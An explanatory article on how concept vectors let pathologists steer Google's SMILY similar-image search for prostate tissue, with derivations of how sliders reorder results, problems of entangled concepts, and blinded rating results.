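# Steering medical image search with clinical concepts: how concept vectors become user controls, and how far they can be trusted

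## Similar-image search in medicine and the idea of a concept direction

Similar-image search, or content-based image retrieval, takes an image as its query and returns the stored images that most resemble it. In medicine the stored images, called the gallery, come from past patients with a recorded diagnosis, so a doctor can compare a new case with old ones. This is useful to pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. In 2019 researchers at Google gave such a search engine controls that let a pathologist ask for more or less of a named clinical feature, and tested them on prostate cancer.

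Pathologists grade prostate cancer on the Gleason scale, where a higher grade means a more dangerous tumour. At grade 3 the cancerous glands are still separate; at grade 4 many have merged, which pathologists call gland fusion. The change is gradual and the two grades can look alike, yet the grade usually determines whether the patient gets surgery, chemotherapy or watchful waiting.

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, describe what pathologists do when they are unsure of a diagnosis. They form a hypothesis (such as grade 3), list the alternatives to rule out (such as grade 4), and weigh the evidence for each. If they are still unsure, they ask a colleague, order another test, or search textbooks and online collections for images that look like the case.

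A pathologist can find a slide by typing a description into an archive's search box, but must then find the right spot on it by eye, because the written report describes the whole slide or a set of slides. A digitised slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, and a tumour 100 pixels across fills a millionth of that area. Avoiding this search by eye is the main reason to search by image instead.

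### How an embedding search works

Google's controls are built on SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similar Image Search for Histopathology*. SMILY relies on a neural network that converts a small patch of a slide, 300 pixels square, into a list of 128 numbers called the patch's embedding. These numbers serve as coordinates for the patch in a 128-dimensional space, and the network is trained to place similar images close together.

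Training works on images three at a time. Each triplet consists of a reference image $I$, another picture $I^+$ from its own class, and a picture $I^-$ from some other class. Writing $f(I)$ for the embedding of $I$, training adjusts the network so that, for as many triplets as possible,

$$\lVert f(I)-f(I^+)\rVert < \lVert f(I)-f(I^-)\rVert .$$

Two photographs of dogs end up near each other and a photograph of a tree farther away, though nobody specifies which visual features should determine the distances.

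Google trained this network on about 500 million pictures of people, animals, plants and man-made objects, sorted into 18,000 classes. None of the pictures showed tissue. The method assumes that the features that distinguish everyday objects will also distinguish a nerve from an artery. Hegde and colleagues saw two advantages in training without tissue images. Pathologists did not have to label any training images, and the network could not overfit to one laboratory's stains or one make of scanner.

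Searching is then a matter of measuring distances. The engine computes the embedding $q$ of the query patch and compares it with the stored embedding $x$ of each gallery patch by ordinary straight-line distance,

$$d(q,x)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{128}(q_i-x_i)^2},$$

and it returns the patches with the smallest distances, the nearest neighbours. Tissue has no right way up, so SMILY stores eight embeddings for each patch, one for each quarter-turn and mirror image, and shows only the best match among them. It also drops any result within 1,000 pixels of another, so that the user doesn't get the same corner of a slide five times over. With a gallery of about a billion patches and 400 computers sharing the work, the median query took 1.3 seconds.

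The search compares patches by a standard of visual similarity that the network learned from photographs, and it makes no diagnosis. The network has no output for "grade 4" or even for "cancer". If the neighbours of a grade 4 patch are also grade 4, that is because they look alike by this standard.

### How well the search works

Hegde and colleagues counted a search as a success if at least one of the first five results showed the same histologic feature as the query, such as an artery, a nerve or fat. On prostate tissue, with nine such features, SMILY succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for SIFT, an older hand-designed way of describing local detail in an image, and 28.3% for random selection. When SMILY failed, it often returned a similar feature, such as a vein for an artery.

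For Gleason patterns, SMILY scored 76.0% and SIFT 65.2%, but the absolute scores need careful interpretation. The gallery held equal numbers of patches in four categories (no tumour, and patterns 3, 4 and 5), so five random draws would include the right category about 76% of the time ($1-0.75^5\approx0.76$), which is about the same as SMILY's score. However, the same calculation for nine features gives about 45%, whereas Hegde and colleagues measured 28.3% for random selection. Their scoring was therefore probably stricter than they described, and the gap between SMILY and SIFT is better evidence than either score alone.

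Pathologists also rated SMILY's results above randomly drawn ones. Without knowing which kind of set they were viewing, they found a shared histologic feature in 62.1% of SMILY's results on prostate tissue and 26.8% of the random ones.

Those results are from 2019, and later engines have replaced nearly every part of the design. The biggest change is that researchers now mostly use pathology foundation models, large networks that learn from millions of unlabelled tissue patches. In *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) changed only the network in one search engine and searched 11,444 slides covering 117 cancer subtypes. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for the majority diagnosis among the top five results was 27% with a network trained on everyday photographs, and between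 40% and 42% with three foundation models. Despite this large gain, they judged the result inadequate for clinical use.

The parts of a search engine outside the network also have problems. Lahr, Alfasly and colleagues (2024) compared four pathology search engines in *Analysis and Validation of Image Search Engines in Histopathology* and found none that was both accurate and storage-efficient. They had to leave out SMILY, partly because Google had not released its code or its network, so there is no direct measurement of how far the field has advanced since SMILY.

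How well a current engine does depends heavily on how fine a distinction the user needs. The scores that follow use different measures and different slides, so only the broad pattern means much:

- Coarse questions go well. The engine of Liu, Wally and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives*, searches lymph-node slides for others with the same status, tumour or no tumour, and about 90% of its top five results match. For benign against malignant prostate tissue, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, report that the majority of the top five was right for 86.2% of queries.
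- Fine questions go much worse. Liu and colleagues' engine drops to 47% when the slides fall into seven categories of breast tissue. On prostate grades, the pathologist's own question, the best of six networks in *Foundation Models for Histopathology* reached an F1 score of 55%.

Rare tumours are a partial exception. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) used unmodified foundation models to search an archive of 137 cases in 12 diagnostic categories. With the best model, the correct diagnosis appeared among the first five cases 81.3% of the time, averaged over the categories, and came first 62.5% of the time.

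There is also some evidence that retrieval helps pathologists. Wang and colleagues had four pathologists read 50 slides unaided, then reread them a month later with retrieved cases for reference. Mean accuracy rose from 68% to 86%. Most of the gain came from liver cancer grading (51% to 81%), and one reader got slightly worse at spotting metastases. All four read the slides unaided first, and nobody reread them without help for comparison, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

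The newer networks also lack an advantage that Hegde and colleagues hoped to gain by training on photographs, which was robustness to differences in laboratory procedure and scanner hardware. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tests 20 foundation models for this robustness and reports deficits in all 20. Two slides can sit close together in a model's embedding space partly because the same laboratory prepared them.

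### Why one notion of similarity cannot serve every case

The semantic gap is the difference between what an algorithm measures in an image and what an expert understands by it. Better networks narrow this gap, but part of the problem would remain even with a perfect network, because "similar" has no single meaning. Two patches can resemble each other in organ, stain, cancer type or gland shape, and a ranking by distance has to combine all of these into one number. Hegde and colleagues concluded that a search engine with no information about the user's intent should return a broad mix of results, and they suggested letting users supply that information by refining the search interactively.

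Liu and colleagues point out that slides which look alike need not share a diagnosis. Their engine therefore discards every result whose predicted diagnosis differs from the one it predicts for the query. This raises the engine's score, which counts matching diagnoses, but it would be a poor setting for a pathologist deciding between grades 3 and 4, who needs to see both.

Cai and colleagues met with three pathologists for hour-long sessions roughly every other week over several months, first using paper prototypes and cut-out search results and later working software. The pathologists wanted to see the closest look-alikes from *different* diagnostic categories, to guard against a missed diagnosis. One described the worry as "what else could this look like?"

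The pathologists also wanted to choose which kind of similarity counted. Sometimes they wanted to point at a particular gland. Often the feature ran through the whole image, so they couldn't point at it and instead used words like "sheets", "rosette" and "silky". Their choice could also change in the middle of a case. One pathologist imagined caring about inflammation at one moment, then wanting the search engine to ignore it and look at everything around it.

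The request comes from only three pathologists, who were also helping to design the tool, but it is specific, and a search that uses a fixed distance cannot meet it. Cropping the query doesn't help with the pervasive features. The engine needs a way to accept "more gland fusion" as an instruction, even though it works on lists of 128 unlabeled numbers.

### A direction that stands for a concept

The idea that made this possible came from work on language. Networks can embed words as well as images, and researchers noticed that arithmetic on word embeddings gives sensible results. Subtracting the embedding of "queen" from that of "king" yields roughly the same list of numbers as subtracting "woman" from "man":

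$$\text{king}-\text{queen}\approx\text{man}-\text{woman}.$$

The step from the female word to the male one has about the same length and direction in both places. So a direction in the space corresponds to gender, though nobody taught the network that concept.

Word pairs make such a direction easy to find. Gland fusion has no equivalent pairs, because no patient supplies the same tissue both with and without fused glands. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) offered a method that needs only examples. The user collects a probe set of images, some that show the concept and some that don't (the negative set). In some of the paper's experiments, about 30 images from an ordinary search engine were enough. The network turns each image into a point, and a linear classifier is trained to separate the concept images from the negative set with a flat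 boundary. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 128.

If the boundary consists of the points $x$ where $w\cdot x+b=0$, the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the images that have the concept:

$$v=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Kim and colleagues named $v$, the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, the concept activation vector (CAV). The perpendicular is a natural choice because it is the shortest route to a point that the classifier would label as an image with the concept. A step of length $\alpha$ along $v$ raises the classifier's score by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, and no other step of the same length raises it more.

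The classifier may not have learned the concept the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues warn that even two randomly chosen sets of images will produce a vector. In a space of 128 dimensions, a hyperplane can split up to 129 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. Perfect separation of a few dozen labelled images is therefore not evidence that the direction is meaningful.

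Even a meaningful vector can represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and ranked pictures of stripes by the angle between each picture's embedding and the vector. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties using a vector for "model women", the top pictures showed women wearing neckties. Two concepts are entangled when a vector labelled with one also represents the other. A vector for gland fusion could likewise represent a stain or tissue type that occurred with fusion in the probe set.

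### Steering a search and explaining a classifier

Kim and colleagues did not design concept vectors for search. They wanted to find out what a trained classifier responds to, for instance whether stripes matter to a network that labels photographs as "zebra". Their test begins with one image $x$ of a class $k$. Let $f_l(x)$ be the image's activations, the numbers the network computes for it at some inner layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that turns those activations into the network's output for class $k$. The sensitivity of the output to a concept $C$ is its rate of change for a tiny step along the concept vector $v$:

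$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v .$$

If this is positive, nudging the image's activations towards "striped" makes the network more inclined to answer "zebra". The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images for which that holds. If the class has $n$ images, and $n^{+}$ of them have a sensitivity above zero, then

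$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{n^{+}}{n}.$$

If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect on the output can score 1. To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, each time with new random images as the negative set, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ reliably from 0.5. They applied the method to photographs and to a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

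Cai and colleagues took the same kind of vector and did something else with it. They put it behind a slider that adds a multiple of the vector to the embedding of the query,

$$q'=q+\alpha v,$$

and the engine then looks up the nearest neighbours of $q'$ in place of those of $q$. A positive $\alpha$ asks for more of the concept and a negative one for less.

Steering and explaining use the same concept vector but have little else in common. Steering takes a finite step along the vector and returns a set of images, which a pathologist can inspect for fused glands. The results depend on the gallery, so if no stored patch has fused glands, no slider setting will return one. Explaining uses an infinitesimal step and no gallery, and it produces a number about the inside of a network that nobody can check by looking at tissue. It also requires a classifier output for the diagnosis, which steering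 does not. SMILY's network has no such output, so it can't be used to compute a TCAV score for grade 4.

Entanglement therefore causes different problems in search and in TCAV. Suppose a vector for gland fusion also encodes dark staining. A pathologist who moves the slider gets more fused glands but also darker slides, which is a nuisance they can see. Someone who computes a TCAV score with the same vector may get a high value for grade 4 only because the classifier responds to dark stain, and they cannot tell this from the score alone. A low score does not necessarily mean the vector is bad. A classifier that ignores gland fusion should produce a low score even with a vector that returns perfect search results.

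## How a concept slider is built and what it does to a search

Cai and colleagues call their slider tool refine-by-concept. It leaves SMILY's network unchanged and adds only one concept vector per slider, learned from a small set of labelled tissue images.

### From a list of concepts to a vector

The recipe has four steps:

1. Pathologists listed the concepts that matter when they diagnose prostate cancer. The list included components of the tissue (such as stroma, the connective tissue around the glands), faults in slide preparation (such as too much eosin, a pink dye) and visual patterns (such as fused glands).
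2. Two pathologists went through 100 images and marked which of the concepts they saw in each.
3. For each concept, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of the images that show it, and of a random subset that don't, gave the concept vector $V$.
4. Each vector became a slider. At +0.5, for example, the engine runs a new search from $q'=q+0.5V$ instead of the query $q$.

Adding a concept therefore requires some labels but no retraining. Hegde and Cai (2019) present this as the main appeal in *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology*, because users can add concepts that nobody had in mind when the network was trained. In the version pathologists tried, though, the developers had made all the sliders in advance, and Cai and colleagues left it to future work to let users create their own on the spot.

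The recipe fixes the direction of $V$ but not its length, so "+0.5" has no clinical meaning by itself. If $V$ has length 1, +0.5 moves the query half a unit through the embedding space, which could be a small or large change depending on how far apart tissue patches usually lie. A setting of +0.5 on one slider also may not be equivalent to +0.5 on another.

The labels are also cruder than the concept, because gland fusion comes in degrees. Two pathologists can agree about which of two images is more fused but disagree about where "fused" begins. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) addresses the same problem in films, using viewers' tags to learn vectors for words such as "violent". It compares an ordinary classifier with a method that only uses comparisons within one viewer's tags (this viewer called one film violent but not the other). On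 simulated data, where the true order of the items was known, the correlation with that order was 0.57 for the classifier's ranking and 0.67 for the comparison method's. The advantage disappeared when the rankings were tested against real people's judgements of real films, where the classifier scored 0.23 and the comparison method 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. So it's unclear whether pathologists would have got better sliders by comparing images in pairs.

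### How many labels a vector needs

Expert labels are expensive, so Cai and colleagues tested how few are needed to train a concept vector. They trained vectors on different numbers of labeled images and measured each one's cosine similarity to the vector trained on all the labels for that concept. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors trained on 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the full-label vectors.

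A cosine of 0.9 is too high to be chance, since two random directions in 128 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.25. But it still leaves an angle of about 26 degrees between the two vectors. A step of length 1 along such a vector moves the query 0.9 along the full-label vector and 0.44 in an unintended direction perpendicular to it.

The result measures agreement with the full-label vector, not with the true concept. If most of the fused glands among the 100 images came from darkly stained slides, the two vectors could match perfectly while both pointed partly toward dark stain. The comparison may also make the small sets look better than they are, because the 20 images probably came from the full set, in which case the two vectors share some training data.

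Testing the vector on images not used to train it would reveal another kind of failure, in which the embedding doesn't contain the concept. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* tested an artificial tag, "odd year", on embeddings made from viewers' film ratings, which presumably don't depend on whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year. The standard training methods still produced vectors for the tag, but these were right only 51% to 53% of the time on unseen data. SMILY's network learned from photographs of everyday things, so its 128-number embeddings may not capture some features of tissue, and no amount of labelling would produce a working slider for those features.

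### What "less" means

Moving a slider below zero subtracts the vector, and the results sometimes surprised the pathologists during development. They expected the opposite of fused glands to be unfused glands, but the engine sometimes returned tissue with no glands at all.

The likely cause is the negative set, the images without fused glands. Some of these show separate glands, but others show tissue with no glands, so the classifier also uses the mere presence of glands to tell the two groups apart.

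A toy version with two coordinates, one for the presence of glands and one for fusion, makes this concrete. Put fused glands at $(1,1)$, separate glands at $(1,0)$ and glandless tissue at $(0,0)$. If the negative set is half separate glands and half glandless tissue, its average is $(0.5,0)$. For simplicity, take the difference between the two groups' averages as the concept vector, in place of the classifier's perpendicular (the two can differ):

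$$V=(1,1)-(0.5,0)=(0.5,1).$$

Subtracting this from a query with fused glands gives $(0.5,0)$, halfway between separate glands and no glands. If the user moves the slider any further down, tissue without glands ranks first in the results.

To address this, Cai and colleagues trained relative vectors, which Kim and colleagues had proposed for closely related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary vectors overlap considerably. A relative vector comes from a classifier trained to separate one concept from another instead of from random images. For fused glands, the natural opposing concept is separate glands. Both sets of training images now contain glands, so the presence of glands no longer helps the classifier, and the toy vector becomes $(1,1)-(1,0)=(0,1)$. Subtracting it from the fused-gland query gives $(1,0)$, which is what the pathologists expected.

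The relative vector can do worse than the ordinary one when the user asks for more of a concept. Suppose the query shows glandless tissue, at $(0,0)$, and the user asks for more fusion. The ordinary vector moves the query to $(0.5,1)$, much closer to fused glands than to anything else. The relative vector moves it to $(0,1)$, which represents fusion without glands. No tissue looks like that, and the point is as far from fused glands as it is from the glandless tissue where the search began. A relative vector works best when the query already contains the structure whose variants it compares, in this case glands.

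Someone also has to decide what the opposite of each concept is. This is easy for fused glands, but the opposite of an overstained slide could be a well-stained one or a pale one. Cai and colleagues suggest asking users whether they expect the negative end of a slider to mean the absence of a concept or its opposite.

### How moving the query reorders the results

Pathologists later rated search results without knowing which came from a slider, and they found more of the requested concept in the slider results. A short piece of algebra shows why this happens and when a slider will go wrong.

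Let $g$ be the embedding of a gallery image and $a$ the slider's setting. SMILY ranks by straight-line distance, and squaring the distances doesn't change their order. (Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Fine-grained Image Similarity with Deep Ranking*, the source of SMILY's network design, use the squared distance as their definition of similarity.) The squared distance from $g$ to the moved query is

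$$\lVert g-q-aV\rVert^2=\lVert g-q\rVert^2-2aV\cdot(g-q)+a^2\lVert V\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every gallery image. So is the part of the middle term that contains $q$. Neither can affect the order, so the engine in effect sorts the gallery, smallest first, by

$$\lVert g-q\rVert^2-2aV\cdot g .$$

Moving the query is therefore the same as leaving it in place and giving each gallery image a bonus of $2aV\cdot g$. Here $V\cdot g$ is the image's concept score, and the slider sets how much that score counts relative to the image's similarity to the query. Moving the query is easier in practice because the engine can keep using its existing index of the gallery.

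One image can overtake another only if it has the higher concept score. If $g_2$ starts out farther from the query than $g_1$ but scores higher, it takes the lead once

$$a>\frac{\lVert g_2-q\rVert^2-\lVert g_1-q\rVert^2}{2V\cdot(g_2-g_1)} .$$

As $a$ grows, each image's distance to the original query stays fixed, while the bonus grows in proportion to $a$. Past some setting, the bonus outweighs every difference in resemblance, and the ranking depends only on the concept score. Two pathologists with quite different cases who both pushed the slider that far would see the same top images.

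An example with four gallery patches shows all of this. The axes are fusion and stroma, and the query starts at $(0,0)$. The table gives each patch's squared distance from the moved query, with the nearest patch in bold. The first three distance columns use a clean fusion vector, $V=(1,0)$. The last column uses an entangled one, $V=(0.8,0.6)$, also of length 1.

| Patch | Fusion | Stroma | Clean, $a=0$ | Clean, $a=1$ | Clean, $a=3$ | Entangled, $a=1$ |
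|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.05** | 0.65 | 7.85 | 0.61 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.04 | **0.04** | 4.04 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 5.41 | **0.17** |
| D | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 2.25 | **0.25** | 3.25 |

With the clean vector, patch A ranks first when the slider is at zero because it looks most like the query. At $a=1$, B ranks first, with more fusion and little extra stroma. At $a=3$, D ranks first, although it is the least like the query, because it is the most fused. By the formula above, B ranks first for $a$ between about 0.62 and 1.74.

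With the entangled vector, a user who asks for fused glands at $a=1$ gets patch C first. C has fused glands but also a lot of stroma, while B has slightly more fusion and looks more like the query. B now ranks first only when $a$ is between about 0.71 and 0.96, and C ranks first from there to about 3.26. A slider that moves in steps of 0.5 would therefore never put B first.

A second slider could fix this if the engine adds the shifts together. Setting a clean stroma slider to −0.6 makes the total shift $(0.8,0.6)-(0,0.6)=(0.8,0)$, and B ranks first again. But the user has to notice the problem and have a slider for the unwanted feature, and there is unlikely to be one for the make of scanner.

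### Asking for a moderate amount

It may seem odd that D doesn't win at $a=1$, given that it has by far the highest concept score. The explanation is that squared distance already includes a penalty for overshooting. If $V$ has length 1, the squared distance from the moved query splits into two parts,

$$\lVert g-q'\rVert^2=\big(V\cdot(g-q)-a\big)^2+r^2,$$

where $r$ is the distance between $g$ and $q$ at right angles to $V$. A user who sets the slider to $a$ is thus asking for images whose concept score is higher than the query's by exactly $a$, and which otherwise look like the query. Too much fusion counts against a patch as much as too little. This suits a pathologist who is deciding between Gleason grades 3 and 4 and wants to see the steps in between.

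Concept vectors don't always allow such a request. The film recommender predicts a viewer's rating from the dot product of the viewer's embedding and the film's. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* points out that a linear concept vector then implies that each viewer wants either the most or the least violent films, so the model can't represent a preference for "somewhat violent" ones. The researchers therefore took the vector from an inner layer of the network, which let the concept follow a curve in the final embedding space. For RankNet, the comparison method described above, this raised accuracy on real film tags from 80.3% to 82.0%.

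A search by distance avoids the limitation only while the target lies within the range of the gallery. Once the user asks for more fusion than any stored patch has, pushing the slider further only makes the search favour the patches with the most fusion and give less weight to everything else.

### The same result for cosine search

Some search engines scale every embedding to length 1 and rank by cosine similarity instead of distance. (SMILY's design doesn't require this. Wang, Song and colleagues normalise the parts of the embedding before a last linear layer combines them, so the finished embeddings can differ in length.) For a gallery image $g$ of length 1, the similarity to the moved query is

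$$\cos(g,q')=\frac{g\cdot q+aV\cdot g}{\lVert q+aV\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the same for every gallery image, so the ranking depends only on $g\cdot q+aV\cdot g$, which is again similarity to the query plus a bonus for the concept.

In cosine search, if $V$ also has length 1, both $g\cdot q$ and $V\cdot g$ lie between −1 and 1, so $a$ is the concept's weight relative to the query. At $a=1$ one concept has the same weight as the entire query, and at $a=10$ it has ten times the weight. Cosine search therefore doesn't prevent the concept from outweighing the query.

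### Less of a concept is not the same as ignoring it

One of the pathologists who helped design SMILY wanted to make the search ignore inflammation, which a concept slider can't do. Moving an inflammation slider down shifts the search toward patches with less inflammation than the query, so patches with the same amount are penalized.

To ignore a concept, the engine would have to leave it out of the comparison altogether. With a vector of length 1, that means ranking by

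$$\lVert g-q\rVert^2-\big(V\cdot(g-q)\big)^2 .$$

In the four-patch example, a search that ignores stroma compares patches by fusion alone. It ranks patch C, at a distance of 0.9 from the query, ahead of patch B, at 1.0. The clean fusion slider can't put C ahead of B at any setting of zero or above.

*Latent manipulator* (Raval, Dunnell and Lippman, 2026) applies concept vectors to maps that display a collection of documents as points. Its case studies are a set of research papers and a body of literary text. Like SMILY, it derives the vectors from contrasting examples, but it uses them to reweight the embeddings themselves, so the user can amplify or suppress a concept throughout the map. In SMILY, the slider moves only the query, and the gallery images keep their distances from one another.

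### Cropping a region and picking examples

Cai and colleagues gave SMILY two other refinement tools. In refine-by-region, the user draws a box around part of the query image, and the engine uses the crop as a new query. The gallery holds quarter-size and eighth-size crops as well as full 300-pixel patches, and the engine searches only the stored crops of a similar size. The network accepts only certain shapes, so if the user draws a long thin box, the interface outlines the nearest acceptable shape in red. Early testers had asked to see which part of their crop the network would receive.

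Cropping is the only one of the three tools that lets the user select by location. If a patch contains a small suspicious gland beside a large harmless one, the network mixes both into the same 128 numbers, and no slider can select one gland and exclude the other. A crop can remove the harmless gland even if it has no name or concept vector. But cropping can't isolate a pattern that runs through the whole image or add anything the image lacks.

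In refine-by-example, the user picks search results that show the right thing. The engine averages their embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and searches from the average:

$$q'=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i .$$

The original query no longer plays any part. Cai and colleagues chose this because testers found the results easier to interpret when they stayed close to the chosen examples. The average has a convenient property:

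$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert g-x_i\rVert^2=n\lVert g-q'\rVert^2+\text{a constant},$$

so a gallery image ranks highly if its total squared distance to all the examples is small.

Averaging keeps what the examples have in common and sets everything else to a middling value. This lets pathologists search for a quality that has no slider and perhaps no agreed name, such as the "silky" look one of them described. But averaging also keeps features the user didn't mean to search for. If someone picks patches B and C for their fused glands, the average is $(0.95,0.6)$, so the search also looks for a fair amount of stroma.

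An average can't go beyond its examples either. If the first page of results shows A, B and C, no average of them has a fusion score above 1.0, so patch D will never come first, whereas a slider can move the query far enough to put it there. With a slider, a pathologist can also search for a concept that appears in neither the query nor the results, and so explore what the case would look like if its glands were more fused. But the concept needs a name and a labelled probe set before the search begins.

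### An older idea from text search

Refining a search by example goes back to relevance feedback, which the SMART text-search system popularised around 1970. The user marks some of the returned documents as relevant or not relevant, the system computes a better query, and the cycle repeats. OHSU's *Relevance Feedback*, a set of lecture slides from Oregon Health & Science University, gives the classic formula, known as Rocchio's algorithm:

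$$q_m=\alpha q_0+\beta\,\bar d_r-\gamma\,\bar d_{nr}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the original query, $\bar d_r$ is the average of the documents marked relevant, $\bar d_{nr}$ is the average of those marked not relevant, and the three weights set how much each one counts.

Refine-by-example is this formula with $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, so SMILY discards the original query after a single example. This is unusual, since OHSU recommends letting the original query dominate when the user has judged only a few documents. Cai and colleagues' testers reported a gain in clarity, but the search depends heavily on one or two picks.

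The concept slider fits the same formula. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\gamma=a$ gives

$$q_m=q_0+a(\bar d_r-\bar d_{nr}),$$

which is a slider whose concept vector is the difference between two group averages. SMILY takes its vector from a classifier instead, and the two directions need not coincide.

The difference between averages also has a theoretical justification. According to *The underlying theory* (2008), a page from a Cambridge University Press textbook on information retrieval, this difference is the best possible query for separating relevant from nonrelevant documents under cosine similarity. The textbook then calls this "not terribly useful", because the full set of relevant documents is what the user is trying to find. A concept slider avoids part of this problem by collecting the judgements beforehand. Two pathologists label 100 images once, and every later user can apply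 the result to any query. But the labels record only whether each image showed fused glands, not whether it would have helped with a later user's case.

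## Blinded ratings of search results with and without the slider

In theory, a slider brings up more of its concept as long as its vector matches the labeled concept. Cai and colleagues tested this by having pathologists rate search results, and they tested the cropping and example tools the same way. Raters compared plain and refined search results for the same query and scored, on a 7-point scale, how much of a named concept each set contained. The two sets appeared in random positions, so raters could not tell from the layout which was which.

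### The ratings for the three tools

The slider test covered four concepts: the percentage of stroma, overstaining with eosin, fused glands and tubular glands. Pathologists described common situations where they would want more or less of each concept. A pathologist then chose ten query images per concept to fit those situations, 40 in all. The researchers shifted each query along the concept vector and retrieved its new neighbours.

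A second pathologist tested the example tool on the same 40 queries, refining each search by picking results, and two others did the rating. Cropping only helps with features that occupy a particular part of an image, so it was tested separately on ten images in which the important gland filled about a quarter of the picture. One pathologist cropped the gland and two others rated the results.

| Tool | Queries | Mean rating, plain search | Mean rating, refined search | More of the concept | Tied | Less of the concept |
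|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% | not reported | not reported |
| Examples | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Cropping | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% | 11% | not reported |

All three gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0005 for each). Most ties in the cropping test came from queries whose plain results already showed plenty of the structure.

Cai and colleagues don't define a "case" in the 99% figure. If two pathologists rated all 40 pairs of sets, as they did for the example tool, 99% corresponds to 79 of 80 ratings. Although the paper gives no results by concept, at least 19 of the 20 ratings for each concept must then have gone in the expected direction, so none of the four vectors failed outright. But with only four vectors tested, the ratings are weak evidence of whether a fifth would work.

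The table doesn't show which tool is best. Cropping was tested on different images. The slider and the example tool were tested on the same queries, but a pathologist using examples could only choose from images the search had already returned, while the researchers could move the slider as far as they liked. They don't report how far they moved it.

The shared queries allow a rough check on the raters. The plain search should return the same images in both tests, yet it scored 2.8 in one and 2.6 in the other. Perhaps the plain results looked a little worse next to the slider's. The 0.2-point difference is small compared with the slider's gain of 2.8 points.

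### Why impure examples backfire

In 7% of cases, refining by example produced results with *less* of the concept than before. Cai and colleagues found that this happened either because the search had returned no good examples to pick or because the chosen examples were "impure", meaning they mixed concepts.

An impure example does harm because the pathologist chooses it for one feature, but the embedding summarises the whole patch. Suppose the axes are fusion and stroma again, and the plain results have a fusion score of about 0.3. The pathologist picks a patch with a few fused glands in one corner and stroma everywhere else, and its embedding is, say, $(0.4,1.5)$. The engine then searches from that point. A patch of almost pure stroma at $(0.1,1.5)$ has a squared distance of 0.09, and a patch with well-fused glands at $(1.0,1.0)$ has one of 0.61. The stroma patch ranks first, although it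 has less fusion than the plain results.

Picking more examples helps only if their unwanted features differ. If those features vary independently across $n$ examples, their contribution to the average shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A concept vector is partly protected against this because it comes from comparing two sets of images. If stroma is equally common in the images with fused glands and in the negative set, it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, so the vector should largely leave it out. That may be why Cai and colleagues saw "fewer unintended consequences" with the slider than with examples, but they give no figure for this, and the raters scored only the named concept.

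### Naming the concept from the pictures

The tool evaluation's only direct evidence about unintended changes comes from a small follow-up. Cai and colleagues reasoned that if a vector captures its concept well, a pathologist should recognise the concept from the results. They showed the image sets to a pathologist who had not taken part in the ratings. Without revealing the concept names, they asked the pathologist to describe in their own words what each vector captured.

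For most of the concepts, the pathologist named the correct one and nothing else. For fused glands, the pathologist also named three other concepts. The pathologist said two of these were biologically correlated with gland fusion, and found them less surprising than the third. The paper doesn't identify any of the three.

This is a harder test than the ratings, because a rater asked to score fused glands will look for them, whereas someone without a label has to report whatever stands out. It also exposed a problem that the ratings had missed, in the concept that separates Gleason grade 3 from grade 4. Still, it rests on one person's impressions, and a pathologist is unlikely to mention the make of scanner or a slight shift in colour.

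The two concepts may be correlated in the gallery's images rather than through a fault in the vector. If tissue with fused glands usually has some other feature too, even a perfect fusion slider will return more of that feature. But the vector itself could also be entangled. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives one reason to suspect this. It compares concept vectors from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the vectors closest in direction to the one for "field" are those for "grass" and "earth". The naming test can't distinguish between these two explanations, but comparing the slider's results with patches that pathologists had independently labelled as fused would. If the slider's results have more of the extra feature than those patches do, the vector is adding it.

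### What the ratings leave open

The ratings are good evidence that the slider increases the named concept in the search results. The effect is large, and the raters saw no label showing which set came from the slider, though a set full of fused glands would be fairly easy to recognize. The test did not cover most of the other things a user would want to know about a slider.

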